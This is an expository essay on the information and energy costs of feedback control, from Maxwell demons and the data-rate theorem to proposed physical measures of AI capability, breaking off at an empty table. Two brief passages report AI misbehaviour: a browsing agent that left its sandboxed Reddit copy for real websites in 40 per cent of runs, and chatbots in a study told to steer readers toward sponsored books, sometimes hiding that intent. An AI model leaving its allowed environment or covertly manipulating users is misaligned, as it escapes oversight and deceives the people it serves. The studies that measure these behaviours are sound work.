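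The researchers counted the net number of laps and calculated a driving force from how often the pair was in each arrangement. For weak feedback, the laps per second were proportional to this force, as electric current is to voltage in Ohm's law. The measured slope was 0.047 laps per second for each k_B of driving force, compared with a prediction of 0.055 ± 0.025. The prediction includes a correction for the current's indirect effect on the first skyrmion, through the second. Miki and colleagues estimated that the heat absorbed was at most 23.6 per cent of the energy equivalent of the information.

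In quantum engines, the measurement can supply energy as well as information. Wei, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Demonstration of a Measurement-Feedback Quantum Information Engine*, report an efficiency of 59.1 per cent for an engine made from one calcium ion. The input in this figure includes the energy that the measurement gives the ion and a calculated minimum for resetting the controller, a step they did not carry out. Reading the ion also heated it, so they could not act on each result immediately. Instead, they measured how often each result occurred, then cooled the ion, prepared it again in the matching state and applied the corresponding action.

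Most of these accounts still leave out the detector. Trigal and Sánchez (2026), in *Noninvasive and nonadiabatic quantum Maxwell demon*, propose a pair of quantum dots with a detector that registers only whether an electron is present, without disturbing which dot it is in. In their calculations, the demon can cool both ends of the circuit and generate power while doing almost no work. But they leave out the entropy produced by continuous measurement, which they expect to be far more than the demon removes.

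### What a bit is worth at different temperatures

The work that one bit can provide is proportional to temperature, and these engines cover a wide range:

| Engine | Temperature | k_BT ln 2 (joules) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calcium ion | 50 billionths of a kelvin (effective) | 4.8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Single-electron box | 0.1 K | 9.6 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| Germanium dot | 0.18 K | 1.7 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Silicon transistors | 300 K | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ |

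One bit corresponds to 3,000 times as much energy at room temperature as in the single-electron box, and about six billion times as much as in the ion engine, although the amount of information is the same. Suppose a controller has to make sure that a two-state system ends up in the left-hand state, where it would be half the time at equilibrium. Success counts as one bit of optimization power at any temperature, but the minimum energy required depends on the temperature. A measure in joules would therefore score a controller at room temperature 3,000 times higher than one at the temperature of the single-electron box for achieving the same result.

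Dividing the joules by k_BT ln 2 removes the discrepancy, but only by turning them back into bits. It also requires a single temperature, and the on-chip demon experiment had two. The demon was at 55 millikelvin before it started working, and the transistor was at 62, according to the best fit to the cooling. At these temperatures, producing a nat of information generates at least 7.6 × 10⁻²⁵ joules of heat in the demon, and the same nat permits up to 8.6 × 10⁻²⁵ joules of cooling in the transistor.

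A larger temperature difference between the controller and the engine would not produce net work, because keeping the controller cold also takes work. A controller could erase its records at 0.1 K, using 9.6 × 10⁻²⁵ joules per bit, and use the information in a Szilard engine at 300 K to gain 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. But erasure releases heat that must be removed, and even an ideal refrigerator needs 2,999 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 0.1 K to a room at 300 K. Erasure and refrigeration together take 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, exactly what the engine gains.

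## The information rate needed to keep a system on target

The energy equivalent of a bit depends on temperature, but the number of bits a task requires can often be calculated without knowing the temperature. Many control tasks are ongoing. A thermostat has to keep regulating a room's heat, and someone balancing a broom has to keep moving their hand, so the natural unit for such tasks is bits per second.

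### The data-rate theorem

An unstable system drifts away from its target on its own, and it moves faster the farther away it is. Sahai and Mitter (2006), in *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, give an example in which the distance from the target grows 1.5-fold at each step, and then an unpredictable push moves the system by up to half a unit in either direction. The controller receives one bit per step, which tells it whether the system is to the left or the right of the target. Suppose the target is at 0, the system is between −2 and 2, and the bit means "right". The system is then between 0 and 2, and without control it would be between −0.5 and 3.5 at the next step. The controller pushes it 1.5 units to the left, which puts it between −2 and 2 again. One bit per step is therefore enough to keep the system within 2 units of the target indefinitely.

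The data-rate theorem gives the minimum. If distances grow by a factor a at each step, the controller needs at least log₂ a bits per step, which is 0.58 bits in this example. Hespanha, Ortega and Vasudevan, in *Towards the Control of Linear Systems with Minimum Bit-Rate*, prove a version for continuous time with an argument about volumes. At any moment, the controller knows only that the system is somewhere in a certain region. The instability stretches this region, and each bit can at best halve its volume. If distances grow as e^(λt), with a separate λ for each unstable direction, the controller needs at least

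r_min = (1/ln 2) Σ λ_i bits per second,

where the sum covers the unstable directions. Without disturbances, any higher rate is enough to bring the system to the target. The sensor only has to draw a box around the region, cut the box across its longest side and report which half the system is in.

For a broom with its weight concentrated one metre above the hand, λ is about 3.1 per second, so balancing it takes at least 4.5 bits per second. If the weight is only 10 centimetres above the hand, balancing it takes at least 14 bits per second.

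The theorem gives the rate needed to keep the system within some finite distance of the target, however large. Greater accuracy takes more information. Kostina and Hassibi (2016), in *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control. Part I*, extend an earlier formula for a system with one unstable direction and bell-shaped random disturbances of variance V. When only the distance from the target matters, keeping its mean square at b takes

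log₂ a + ½ log₂[1 + V/(b − V)] bits per step.

The mean square can't be less than V, because no controller can correct a disturbance before it happens. For a = 1.5, the controller needs 1.08 bits per step to keep the mean square within twice this minimum, and 3.9 bits to keep it within 1 per cent of the minimum. As b increases, the second term approaches zero and the rate falls to the data-rate theorem's 0.58 bits. *LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information* (2015) proves the same for systems with several dimensions. The noise affects the rate needed for any particular accuracy, but not the threshold.

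An unreliable connection between sensor and controller can fail to keep the system on target even if its average capacity is unlimited. Suppose the connection delivers the system's exact position half the time and nothing the other half. Its average capacity is unlimited because an exact position takes infinitely many digits. But a run of n failures has probability 2⁻ⁿ and lets the squared distance grow 2.25ⁿ-fold, so the mean squared distance has no upper limit. Sahai and Mitter conclude that ordinary channel capacity is the wrong quantity for control. Control depends on how quickly the controller can correct its mistakes about old messages, because the effects of those mistakes keep growing.

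The classical theorem also assumes that the sensor measures the state perfectly and that information is lost only on the way to the controller. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the readings of an imperfect sensor must themselves contain at least r_min of new information about the unstable part of the system. This may not be enough, because a reading can contain a lot of information without reducing the variance. For example, a reading might give the exact distance from the target but not the side. If both sides are equally likely, the variance is on average as large after the reading as before. Li and colleagues calculate how much extra information makes up for this, and find that none is needed for sensors whose output is proportional to the state, with Gaussian noise added.

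All these results are for linear systems, in which doubling the distance from the target doubles the drift away from it. For such systems, similar methods work whether the goal is to reach a point, stay in a region or remain bounded on average. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) points out that for nonlinear systems these are fundamentally different problems. For stable systems, the data-rate theorem gives a required rate of zero. A bead in a laser trap is stable in every direction, but holding it more tightly than the trap does still takes information.

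### The passive entropy rate

Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, found a limit that applies to stable and unstable systems, linear or not, with random disturbances. Imagine switching the controller off. The system starts to drift and spread out, and its entropy starts to rise. The rate of this rise at the moment of switching off is the passive entropy rate, Ṡ_p. The theorem is

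İ ≥ Ṡ_p,

where İ is the rate at which information flows from the state of the system to the control actions. It counts only what each action adds to the actions before it.

The proof assumes that the controller holds the system in a steady state, where the probabilities of its states no longer change. It also assumes that the passive dynamics, or how the system behaves without control, depend only on the current state.

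1. Divide time into short intervals. In each one, the controller shifts the system from x to y, and the passive dynamics then carry it from y to x′.
2. Since x and x′ have the same distribution, the controller has to remove exactly as much entropy as the passive dynamics add. This amount is H(x) − H(y).
3. Now imagine an observer who can see the controller's actions but not the system. Each action shifts the system by an amount the observer knows, so the shift itself doesn't change the observer's uncertainty. But the choice of action reveals something about the state. The observer's uncertainty therefore falls by I_new, the information in the latest action that earlier actions did not already supply.
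4. Let A be the record of earlier actions and A′ the same record with the latest action added. Writing the entropies in step 2 in terms of the observer's uncertainty gives H(x) − H(y) = I_new + I(x;A) − I(y;A′).
5. The passive dynamics take no account of the record, so they can only weaken its connection with the system. This means that I(y;A′) is at least I(x′;A′), which in a steady state equals I(x;A). The last two terms in step 4 therefore add up to zero or less, and H(x) − H(y) is at most I_new.

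Dividing by the length of the interval gives the theorem. İ also includes any information the latest action provides about earlier states, which can only make İ larger. The result uses only probabilities, like the limit on how much entropy a single observation lets a controller remove.

### Why the best controller makes mistakes

The simplest example is a bit that flips at random at a rate γ_f, whatever its current value. The controller's job is to keep it at 0 with probability ρ. When control stops, this probability starts to fall at a rate of (2ρ − 1)γ_f, and each small amount of probability that moves from 0 to 1 adds ln[ρ/(1 − ρ)] times as much entropy. The limit is therefore

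İ ≥ (2ρ − 1) γ_f ln[ρ/(1 − ρ)] nats per unit time.

For γ_f = 1, this gives the following rates in bits. The last column is the expected optimization power at any one moment, if the baseline is a bit left alone:

| Probability of 0 | Minimum information rate (bits per unit time) | Expected optimization power (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 6.5 | 0.99 |
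| 0.999 | 9.9 | 0.999 |

Optimization power can't exceed one bit here, because a bit left alone is at 0 half the time. But the information rate needed to keep the bit at 0 has no upper limit, because a nearly perfect controller has to detect each random flip almost immediately.

For ρ = 0.7, the controller that reaches the minimum information rate sometimes flips the bit in the wrong direction. It flips a 1 to 0 at a rate of 2.33 and a 0 to 1 at a rate of 0.43, so three in ten of its flips are wrong. For the same ρ, a controller that flips the bit only when it is at 1 uses 0.67 bits per unit time, by Leighton and colleagues' formulas, which is over a third more than the minimum.

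This controller reverses the passive dynamics in probability, so its flips have the same statistics as the random flips run backward in time. If it finds the bit at 0, it calculates the probability that a random flip just brought the bit there from 1, and flips it back to 1 with that probability. It treats a 1 in the same way.

The mistakes reduce the information the controller needs because its actions reveal less about the bit. Just after the error-free controller flips the bit, an observer who sees only the controller's actions knows that the bit is at 0. The task doesn't require that certainty, and the next random flips destroy it. The controller that makes mistakes flips the bit at the same average rate regardless of what happened before, so its past actions carry no information about the bit's current state, and none is wasted.

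The controller that uses less information has to act more often, making one flip per unit time on average, compared with 0.4 for the error-free controller. If each flip takes energy, the error-free controller could use less energy overall, even though it uses more information.

Leighton and colleagues prove that reversing the passive dynamics is optimal when the random changes don't depend on the state, as is the case for this bit. They conjecture that it is nearly optimal for other systems. For example, holding the variance of a bead in a spring-like trap at a fifth of its natural value takes at least 4 nats per relaxation time, and the reversing controller uses 4.03.

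### Holding a particle in place

For a particle that diffuses freely along a line, the passive entropy rate is D/σ² nats per second, where D is the diffusion coefficient and σ is the spread the controller maintains. A bead one micrometre across in water has a D of about 0.5 square micrometres per second. Holding it to a spread of 100 nanometres therefore requires at least about 75 bits per second, and a spread of 10 nanometres requires a hundred times as much.

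Leighton and colleagues also consider a particle on a sombrero-shaped surface, with a hump in the middle and a circular valley around it that has a radius of 1 in their units. A controller might try to keep the particle on top of the hump, which is unstable, or at one point in the valley, which is stable except for random drift along the valley.

For the hump, the data-rate theorem gives a threshold of 2 nats per unit time. At this rate, the new limit implies that the particle's root-mean-square distance from the top is at least 1, which is the distance to the valley. Keeping that distance within 0.2 takes about 102 nats per unit time. The data-rate theorem gives no useful limit for the point in the valley, but keeping the particle equally close to that point still takes about 98 nats per unit time. When the controller holds the particle this tightly, it uses nearly all the information to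 counteract random motion, so the target's stability makes little difference.

### Bacteria that swim towards food

Many bacteria swim towards higher concentrations of food, but collisions with water molecules keep turning them off course. In Leighton and colleagues' two-dimensional model, a cell swims at a constant speed and its heading diffuses with coefficient D_r. When information is scarce, the highest average speed towards the food, as a fraction of swimming speed, is

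√(İ/2D_r).

Doubling the speed towards the food therefore takes four times as much information. Experiments on bacteria suggest an information rate of around 0.01 bits per second. If D_r is 0.1 per second, so that a cell loses its heading in about ten seconds, a cell with this information rate can move towards the food at no more than 19 per cent of its swimming speed.

The best controller would steer the cell smoothly, but it would need to know whether the food is to the left or the right. Bacteria typically sense only whether the concentration is rising or falling. *E. coli* swims straight, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. In the model, this strategy performs well below the limit. Other species, including *Vibrio cholerae*, reverse direction instead of tumbling. Leighton and colleagues prove that when information is scarce, no strategy does better than reversing for a cell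 that can't tell left from right, even if the strategy uses memory.

They suggest that these species may have evolved to navigate optimally. This is plausible, but the proof establishes only that reversing would be the best use of scarce information, not that scarcity is why these species reverse. Energy is probably less important here because, as du Buisson and colleagues point out, the energy a cell uses to process signals is usually small compared with the benefit of reaching new food.

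### Maximum power needs unlimited information

For the engine that uses feedback to lift a bead against gravity, the second law already limits the power to k_BT times the information rate. This leaves open whether the engine could reach its maximum power with a finite amount of information. Leighton and colleagues show that it can't. Let p be the power in k_BT per relaxation time, i the information rate in nats per relaxation time, and δ, as before, how far the bead hangs below the trap's centre, in thermal spreads. Then

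p + (p/δ)² ≤ i/(1 + i).

For δ = 0.8, the value in one of the experiments, the two limits are:

| Information rate, i | Limit on power from the second law | Limit on power from the passive entropy rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.54 |
| unlimited | unlimited | 0.54 |

At maximum power, the bead would always be exactly the same distance below the centre of the trap. Because the bead diffuses, removing all the randomness from that distance takes an infinite information rate. In practice the last few per cent of power hardly matter, and a rate of 10 nats per relaxation time is enough for 94 per cent of the maximum.

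The real engine can't exceed about 0.29, because its controller only makes moves that do no work on the bead. The limit of 0.54 applies to controllers whose individual moves can put energy into the trap or take it out, as long as the total averages zero. In simulations, a controller that uses this freedom to reverse the passive dynamics performs much better than the one in the experiment.

### Cooling a particle with light

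Feedback can also cool a particle by opposing its motion. Dechant, Hüpfl and colleagues (2025), in *Precision and cost of feedback cooling*, consider a particle in surroundings at temperature T that a controller keeps at a lower temperature T_K, as measured by its average kinetic energy. For each direction of motion, the controller has to remove entropy at a rate of at least

Γ(T/T_K − 1) nats per second,

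where Γ is the rate at which friction slows the particle. A bead in a spring-like trap obeys the same formula, with its relaxation rate in place of Γ and its natural variance divided by the target variance in place of T/T_K. In one set of experiments, researchers cooled small particles from 300 K to about 1.5 millikelvin, with Γ about 2.9 per second. The formula gives about 830,000 bits per second for each direction.

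A real controller has to gather more information than this. Dechant and colleagues prove that the rate at which it learns about the particle equals the rate at which it removes entropy plus a positive excess. The excess depends on how precise the force is. Ideally, the force would depend only on the particle's velocity, but a real controller makes errors, so the force fluctuates around its intended value. Let R be the rate of entropy removal, E the excess information rate and F the mean squared error of the force. Then

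E × F ≥ (friction coefficient) × k_BT × R²,

with R and E in nats per second. Making the force perfectly precise would take an infinite information rate, while eliminating the excess would take an infinitely strong, wildly fluctuating force. The reversing controller for a diffusing particle is an example of the second extreme, because it shakes the particle as hard as the water does.

This trade-off matters because pushing a particle with a laser takes at least 150 million watts per newton. Dechant and colleagues calculate that cooling to 1.5 millikelvin takes at least 0.0018 milliwatts in total, while the lasers in experiments typically use about 1 milliwatt. The thermodynamic minimum for removing the entropy is only about 10⁻¹⁵ watts, roughly a billion times less than their calculated minimum.

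Under these conditions, it makes sense to use more information so that less force is needed. In a model of a single trapped particle, the settings that reach the lowest temperature, 0.5 per cent of the surrounding temperature, use 1.2 milliwatts. The most efficient settings reach 2.6 per cent and use 0.042 milliwatts. Better measurements allow lower temperatures, but reducing the lowest attainable temperature tenfold requires about 10,000 times less measurement noise.

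### Bits per second as a unit of steering

The passive entropy rate has a fixed unit and applies equally to a bit, a bead and a bacterium. It doesn't require the system to start in thermal equilibrium, or anyone to decide whether an energy account should include the camera or the power station. Leighton and colleagues show that the controller must also produce at least k_BT of heat for each nat of passive entropy if it is in contact with surroundings at temperature T and acts only on its own internal state. The limit on information doesn't depend on either condition.

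The baseline is also easier to specify than the one for optimization power, because it covers only the moment after control stops. An experimenter can measure how fast a bead diffuses and what forces act on it, then calculate the rate from the bead's distribution. This is much harder for a system with many interacting parts, such as a company.

A disadvantage of looking only at that first moment is that the same optimization power can require very different information rates. Keeping a bit at 0 with probability 0.99 gives the same optimization power whether the bit flips on average once a second or once a century, since either bit would eventually be at 0 half the time if left alone. But the bit that flips once a century needs about three billion times less information per second.

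The passive entropy rate is also a minimum, so it doesn't measure how much information a particular controller uses. The actual rate is hard to measure because it depends on the whole history of states and actions. It also depends on what counts as control. Suppose you add a second spring to a bead's trap, which narrows the bead's spread without any measurement. If the spring is part of the passive dynamics, the bead is in equilibrium and the passive entropy rate is zero, but if the spring counts as the controller, you could work out the bead's exact position from the spring's force at each moment, so the information rate is infinite.

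As with the other physical measures, the required rate doesn't depend on which state is the goal. Holding the bit at 1 with probability 0.99 takes the same 6.5 bits per unit time as holding it at 0, and holding the system at any point in the sombrero's valley takes the same rate as holding it at any other.

If the goal is to spread a system out, the passive entropy rate can be negative. Suppose someone wants a trapped bead to have five times its natural variance. When control stops, the bead's entropy initially falls at 0.8 nats per relaxation time. The controller can fully achieve this goal without any information, by shaking the bead at random with the right strength, and the bead would not have spread this far without control. The theory also covers only steady states, and Leighton and colleagues leave tasks such as moving a system from one state to another by a deadline to future work.

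## Physical measures proposed for AI systems

AI systems are much harder to model than a bit or a bead, but several papers from 2025 and 2026 propose physical measures for them. Most of these measures divide something an AI system achieves by the energy it uses or the information it processes, so the results depend heavily on what counts as an achievement.

### Making rare outcomes likelier

The proposal closest to optimization power comes from Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*. It measures how much a system raises the probability of outcomes that are rare by default but valid. What counts as valid depends on the field. A valid sentence might be one that is grammatical and relevant, and a valid program might be one that passes its tests. Let V be a set of such outcomes, P₀(V) its baseline probability and P(V) its probability when the system acts. The rare-valid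 lift is

L = [P(V) − P₀(V)] / P₀(V).

Adding 1 gives the ratio P(V)/P₀(V), and so

log₂(L + 1) = log₂[1/P₀(V)] − log₂[1/P(V)].

This is the number of bits by which the system makes V less surprising. If the system always lands in V, the last term is zero and the gain equals the optimization power of reaching V. Suppose programs written by a small language model pass certain tests one time in 1,000, and programs written by a larger model pass them 60 per cent of the time. With the small model as the baseline, the larger one has a lift of 599, or 9.2 bits out of a possible 10.

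Chattopadhyay argues that a high lift requires an accurate internal model of the world, including the system's own place in it. Let Φ be the fraction of V, weighted by baseline probability, that the system recognizes using its internal model. If the system can multiply the probability of a recognized outcome by at most α, then L ≤ (α − 1)Φ. For example, if α = 1,000 and Φ = 0.1, the lift is at most about 100.

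However, the proof assumes that the system never makes an unrecognized outcome more likely. A piston can't recognize outcomes, but when it pushes 100 gas particles into half of their box, it raises the probability of that arrangement from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1, a lift of about 10³⁰. The theorem excludes the piston by assumption, so a high lift alone doesn't show that a system contains a model.

The paper applies this scale to very different systems. A Maxwell's demon that lowers the entropy of a gas by 10⁻¹⁹ joules per kelvin has a lift of about 10³¹⁴⁶, or roughly 10,450 bits. Because the baseline here is thermal, the bits convert to a minimum energy of 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules at 300 K. The lift is much lower for writers, at 5 × 10¹⁴ (48.8 bits) for an expert human and 6.25 × 10¹³ (45.8 bits) for OpenAI's GPT-5.

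### Where the scores for writing come from

Chattopadhyay calculates the two writing scores in four steps:

1. An earlier estimate puts the number of interpretable English sentences of about 3 to 20 words at 5 × 10²¹. The baseline is a sentence picked from these at random.
2. The target is the set of exceptionally good sentences. Assuming 2,000 great works with 5,000 sentences each, there are 10⁷ of them, so the baseline probability is 2 × 10⁻¹⁵.
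3. An expert human trying to write such a sentence is assumed to succeed about every time. This gives L + 1 = 5 × 10¹⁴.
4. GPT-5's success rate comes from comparing how unpredictable the two kinds of text are. Human prose has an entropy of 0.77 bits per character and GPT-5's has 0.74. Over 100 characters the gap adds up to 3 bits, so GPT-5's success rate is taken to be 2⁻³, or one eighth, of the human's.

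The human score is the ratio of two estimated counts. Nobody judged whether any sentence was good, so the score would be the same even if all the human writing were bad. The only measurements are the entropy rates, from 4,341 texts in Project Gutenberg (a library of mostly old books) and 197 long pieces by GPT-5. The entropy rates of the Gutenberg texts have a standard deviation of 0.12 bits per character, four times the gap between the human and GPT-5 averages. By the same formula, a Gutenberg text with an entropy rate one standard deviation below the human average would score 12 bits less than the average human text, well below GPT-5.

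The fourth step also raises a generator's score for unpredictability alone. A generator with an entropy rate of 0.80 bits per character would get a success rate eight times the human's, which is impossible because the human's is already about 1. Raising a language model's temperature, which makes its choice of words more random, would tend to raise its score. Chattopadhyay warns in the same paper that more random text is often incoherent and that entropy and lift are different. Chattopadhyay treats the GPT-5 score as an order-of-magnitude estimate and includes a correction term, but sets it to zero.

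The definition allows a much better experiment. Researchers can run the model being tested and a baseline model many times, and count how often each passes an automatic check, such as a set of tests or a proof checker. The resulting lift would be a real measurement, though only relative to that baseline.

### What an agent could do and what it does

Unlike lift, empowerment doesn't require a target. It is the largest mutual information an agent can create between its actions and later states or observations. An agent that can reliably bring about any of eight distinguishable outcomes has 3 bits of empowerment, even if it never acts.

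Empowerment is the largest mutual information over all ways of choosing actions, so it can be much higher than the mutual information when actions are random. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 possible actions, 99 of which have the same effect. If the agent picks actions at random, the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits, because it rarely picks the one action with a different effect. Its empowerment is 1 bit, because it could choose that action half the time.

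Empowerment is therefore a capacity, and an agent may use little of it. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measures the influence that language model agents actually exert. Suppose an agent takes an action in state s, and a random number of steps later the world is in state s*. The agent's "effective empowerment" is the mutual information between the action and s*, given s, averaged over the states the agent visits. The baseline is what usually follows s when the agent behaves normally.

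The data are records of what the agent observed and did. Text can describe the same state in many ways, so simple counting doesn't work. Song and colleagues therefore train neural networks to distinguish the observation that followed an action from observations taken from other runs. The more that knowing the action helps the networks do this, the more information the action carries about what came next. The researchers checked the method on two small games, moving around a 5-by-5 grid and solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also calculate the true values. The rank correlations between estimated and true values were 0.80 to 0.94.

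Removing the instruction to reason step by step before acting cut the agents' effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a grid game and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in Tower of Hanoi. When Song and colleagues made the games harder, effective empowerment fell further below the capacity the rules allowed.

Influence also tended to rise with success in a test of web browsing, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 for three of the four kinds of site. But one model failed at tasks on a copy of Reddit and still had a high influence score, partly because it left the copy for real websites in 40 per cent of its runs. In a customer-service test that all the models nearly always failed, the smaller ones scored higher because they made up invalid commands, which produced a wide variety of error messages. Effective empowerment counts these effects because it measures influence without reference to a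 goal.

The measure can also miss a large effect. If an agent always takes the same action in a given state, the action carries no information, so the score is zero whatever the action does to the world. A chatbot that recommended the same book to everyone would score zero even if everyone bought it. The agents in the experiments varied their actions partly because each run had a different goal.

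Song and colleagues suggest using the measure to detect when an agent gains access to something new. In one test, agents had to find and enter a login. Typing a valid password scored 0.154 bits on average, and typing an invalid one scored −0.112. The difference is in the expected direction, but the true quantity can't be negative, so the estimates must be off by at least a tenth of a bit.

### Bits per joule

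Neither empowerment nor effective empowerment depends on how much energy the agent uses. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) proposes two ratios that include energy, one for control and one for learning.

The first is empowerment per joule, the largest achievable ratio of

mutual information between actions and a later observation / expected energy used.

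The paper treats this measure as a property of the machine and its surroundings rather than of the program controlling it, so two controllers for the same robot arm would get the same score if they used the same energy. The paper reports no value for any system.

The ratio needs an energy baseline because it can otherwise grow without limit. Suppose an agent can either press a switch, which uses 1 joule, or wait, which uses no energy. It gets 2 bits per joule if it presses half the time, 8.1 if it presses one time in a hundred, and 21.4 if it presses one time in a million, because waiting also conveys information. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore recommend counting all the energy used during the episode, including what the machine draws while idle.

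The second ratio is learned structure per joule. Let Z be the part of the environment that the agent doesn't know in advance. The ratio is

I(agent's memory after learning; Z | its memory before) / energy used.

A robot that uses 100 joules to learn which of 1,024 equally likely mazes it is in gains 10 bits of information, a ratio of 0.1 bits per joule. At 300 K, this ratio can't exceed 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule if the energy counted includes the energy used to prepare blank memory.

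Takahashi and Hayashi use compression in place of Z for language models, because the contents of the internet have no obvious Z as a maze does. They measure how many fewer bits it takes to encode a text using a better model's predictions. They compare two openly available models from the Pythia family, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, trained on the same data. On a standard test of word prediction, the larger model needs 0.45 fewer bits for each token (a word or part of a word), which saves 4.5 × 10⁸ bits over a billion tokens. Training the larger model took an estimated 4.4 × 10⁹ more joules, so the gain is about 0.1 bits per joule.

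The billion tokens are an arbitrary choice. With 100 billion, the same two models would give 10 bits per joule, and the saving would be 4.5 × 10¹⁰ bits. That is more than the larger model could store in its billion parameters at 16 bits each, so the saving can't be the amount the model has learned. The energy is calculated from the number of operations and an assumed efficiency. Takahashi and Hayashi acknowledge that the result depends on such conventions and recommend these ratios only for comparing systems under the same conventions. That seems right, but it means that 0.1 bits per joule can't be compared with the thermodynamic limit of 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule.

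### Work per nat and watts per point

Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, divides energy by information instead. The measure is

χ = W / I_irr,

where I_irr is the information that the agent processes irreversibly, in nats. W is defined as

W = (energy the agent puts into its surroundings) − (ΔA_actual − ΔA_default).

Here ΔA is the change in the free energy of the surroundings, and "default" refers to the same surroundings with a passive object in the agent's place. Subtracting the default excludes events that were already under way. W includes everything the agent sets off, including the output of any amplifiers.

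W measures how much extra free energy is used up because of the agent, so this definition oddly favours destruction over careful work. Someone who nudges a one-kilogram vase off a shelf 1.5 metres high puts in almost no energy, and the surroundings lose 15 joules of free energy, so W is 15 joules. Someone who slowly lifts the vase back puts in 15 joules and raises the free energy of the surroundings by 15 joules, so W is zero.

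Fagan also defines a goal-directed version, which keeps only the part of W relevant to a goal specified from outside. This could work for a machine with a physical task, such as breaking rocks, but it doesn't suit a chatbot that recommends books, because a reader's choice of one novel over another hardly changes any free energy.

The denominator of χ depends on the level of description. If a chip releases 1,000 k_BT of heat for each bit it erases, counting the erased bits gives 0.69 nats per bit, while counting all the entropy it produces gives 1,000. The two values of χ differ by a factor of about 1,400. Fagan presents χ as relative to a chosen scale and boundary.

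The simplest ratio is watts per intelligence. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) divides a system's power consumption by a weighted average or total of its scores on a set of tasks, each scored between 0 and 1. This requires only a power meter and a benchmark. But the formula has no baseline for the score. Suppose a server that uses 1,000 watts gets 95 per cent on a four-option multiple-choice test, and a chip that uses a thousandth of a watt guesses at random and gets 25 per cent. The ratio is about 1,050 watts for the server and 0.004 watts for the chip. A lower ratio is supposed to be better, so the chip ranks far above the server even though it only guesses.

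Perrier derives a thermodynamic minimum for the ratio by assuming that intelligence is at most proportional to the number of irreversible operations. Bennett's reversible computers make this assumption doubtful, because they can in principle compute without irreversible operations. Perrier notes that it is unclear how far the approach generalizes.

A sequel, *Watts-per-Intelligence Part II* (Perrier, 2026), relates speed to knowledge. In a model of computing where solving a problem means searching through possible programs, 20 bits of information about a class of problems can speed up the search by a factor of at most about a million, apart from a constant that depends on the computer. Storing the 20 bits takes energy, so the machine must solve enough problems for the faster searches to save that much energy. The limit on the speedup resembles the limit on how much an observation can add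 to an agent's chance of success. But the information is algorithmic, so nobody can calculate it exactly for a real model.

Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, objects that none of these measures shows which information inside a system is useful to that system. In a toy example, three learners each see two random bits, and only the first bit determines the right action. One learner stores only the first bit, another stores both, and the third stores only the second.

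| What the learner stores | Stored (bits) | Useful (bits) | Minimum energy (k_BT ln 2) | Useful bits per k_BT ln 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First bit | 1 | 1 | 16 | 0.063 |
| Both bits | 2 | 1 | 24 | 0.042 |
| Second bit | 1 | 0 | 16 | 0 |

A measure of stored information would rank the second learner highest, although half of what that learner stores is useless. Djordjevic's measure avoids this problem, but someone has to specify which facts are useful, much as optimization power requires a preference ordering. A learner can also have useful information and act on it wrongly, like a controller with a wiring fault, so Djordjevic proposes reporting the learner's success rate separately.

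### The energy equivalent of advice

Suppose people choose between two options, A and B, and half of them choose A. When an AI advises them to choose A, 70 per cent do. How much has the AI steered them? Several of the measures give an answer in bits, and the answers disagree:

| Measure | Bits |
| --- | --- |
| Relative entropy between choices with and without advice | 0.12 |
| log₂(lift + 1) for A | 0.49 |
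| Increase in expected optimization power, if A is the goal | 0.20 |
| Mutual information between advice and choice, if the AI advises a random half of people | 0.03 |

The measures do not contradict each other, because each quantifies something different. If the AI could recommend either option with equal success, its empowerment over the choice would also be 0.12 bits.

Multiplying the relative entropy of 0.12 bits by k_BT ln 2 converts it to joules, giving 3.4 × 10⁻²² J at 300 K. For a particle equally likely to be in either of two wells at equilibrium, this would be the least free energy needed to raise the probability of one well to 70 per cent. The figure has no such meaning for the advice or for a chess move, because the baseline has no temperature. If room temperature were used, a room 30 kelvins warmer would raise the figure by a tenth, even if the advice had the same effect on people's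 decisions.

The number of joules also does not measure the effect of the advice. It is the same whether the options are two sandwiches or two kinds of surgery, and it does not change if the advice backfires and only 30 per cent choose A. It does not predict how much electricity the AI uses either. If the AI's servers used 1,000 joules to write the advice (an assumed figure), their energy use would be about 3 × 10²⁴ times this number. They would use about the same energy to write a message of the same length on another subject, which would leave the split at 50 per cent.

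### A baseline from a randomized trial

The comparison requires the share of people who would have chosen A without advice, here 50 per cent. Nobody can observe this share for the people who received the advice, but a randomized trial can estimate it from the choices of those who did not. With random assignment, the two groups should otherwise differ only by chance.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran experiments of this kind with 2,012 people who often read e-books. Each person browsed a real catalogue and picked a book to receive afterwards. The researchers had secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top. The others talked to a chatbot based on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

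The most useful baseline is a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. Another group used the same interface and the same models, but the chatbot had instructions to persuade people to pick sponsored books. In two further groups, the chatbot also tried to persuade, either with the books openly labelled "Sponsored" or while hiding its intention. The bits in this table use the neutral chatbot as the baseline:

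| Chatbot | Picked a sponsored book | log₂(lift + 1) (bits) | Relative entropy (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
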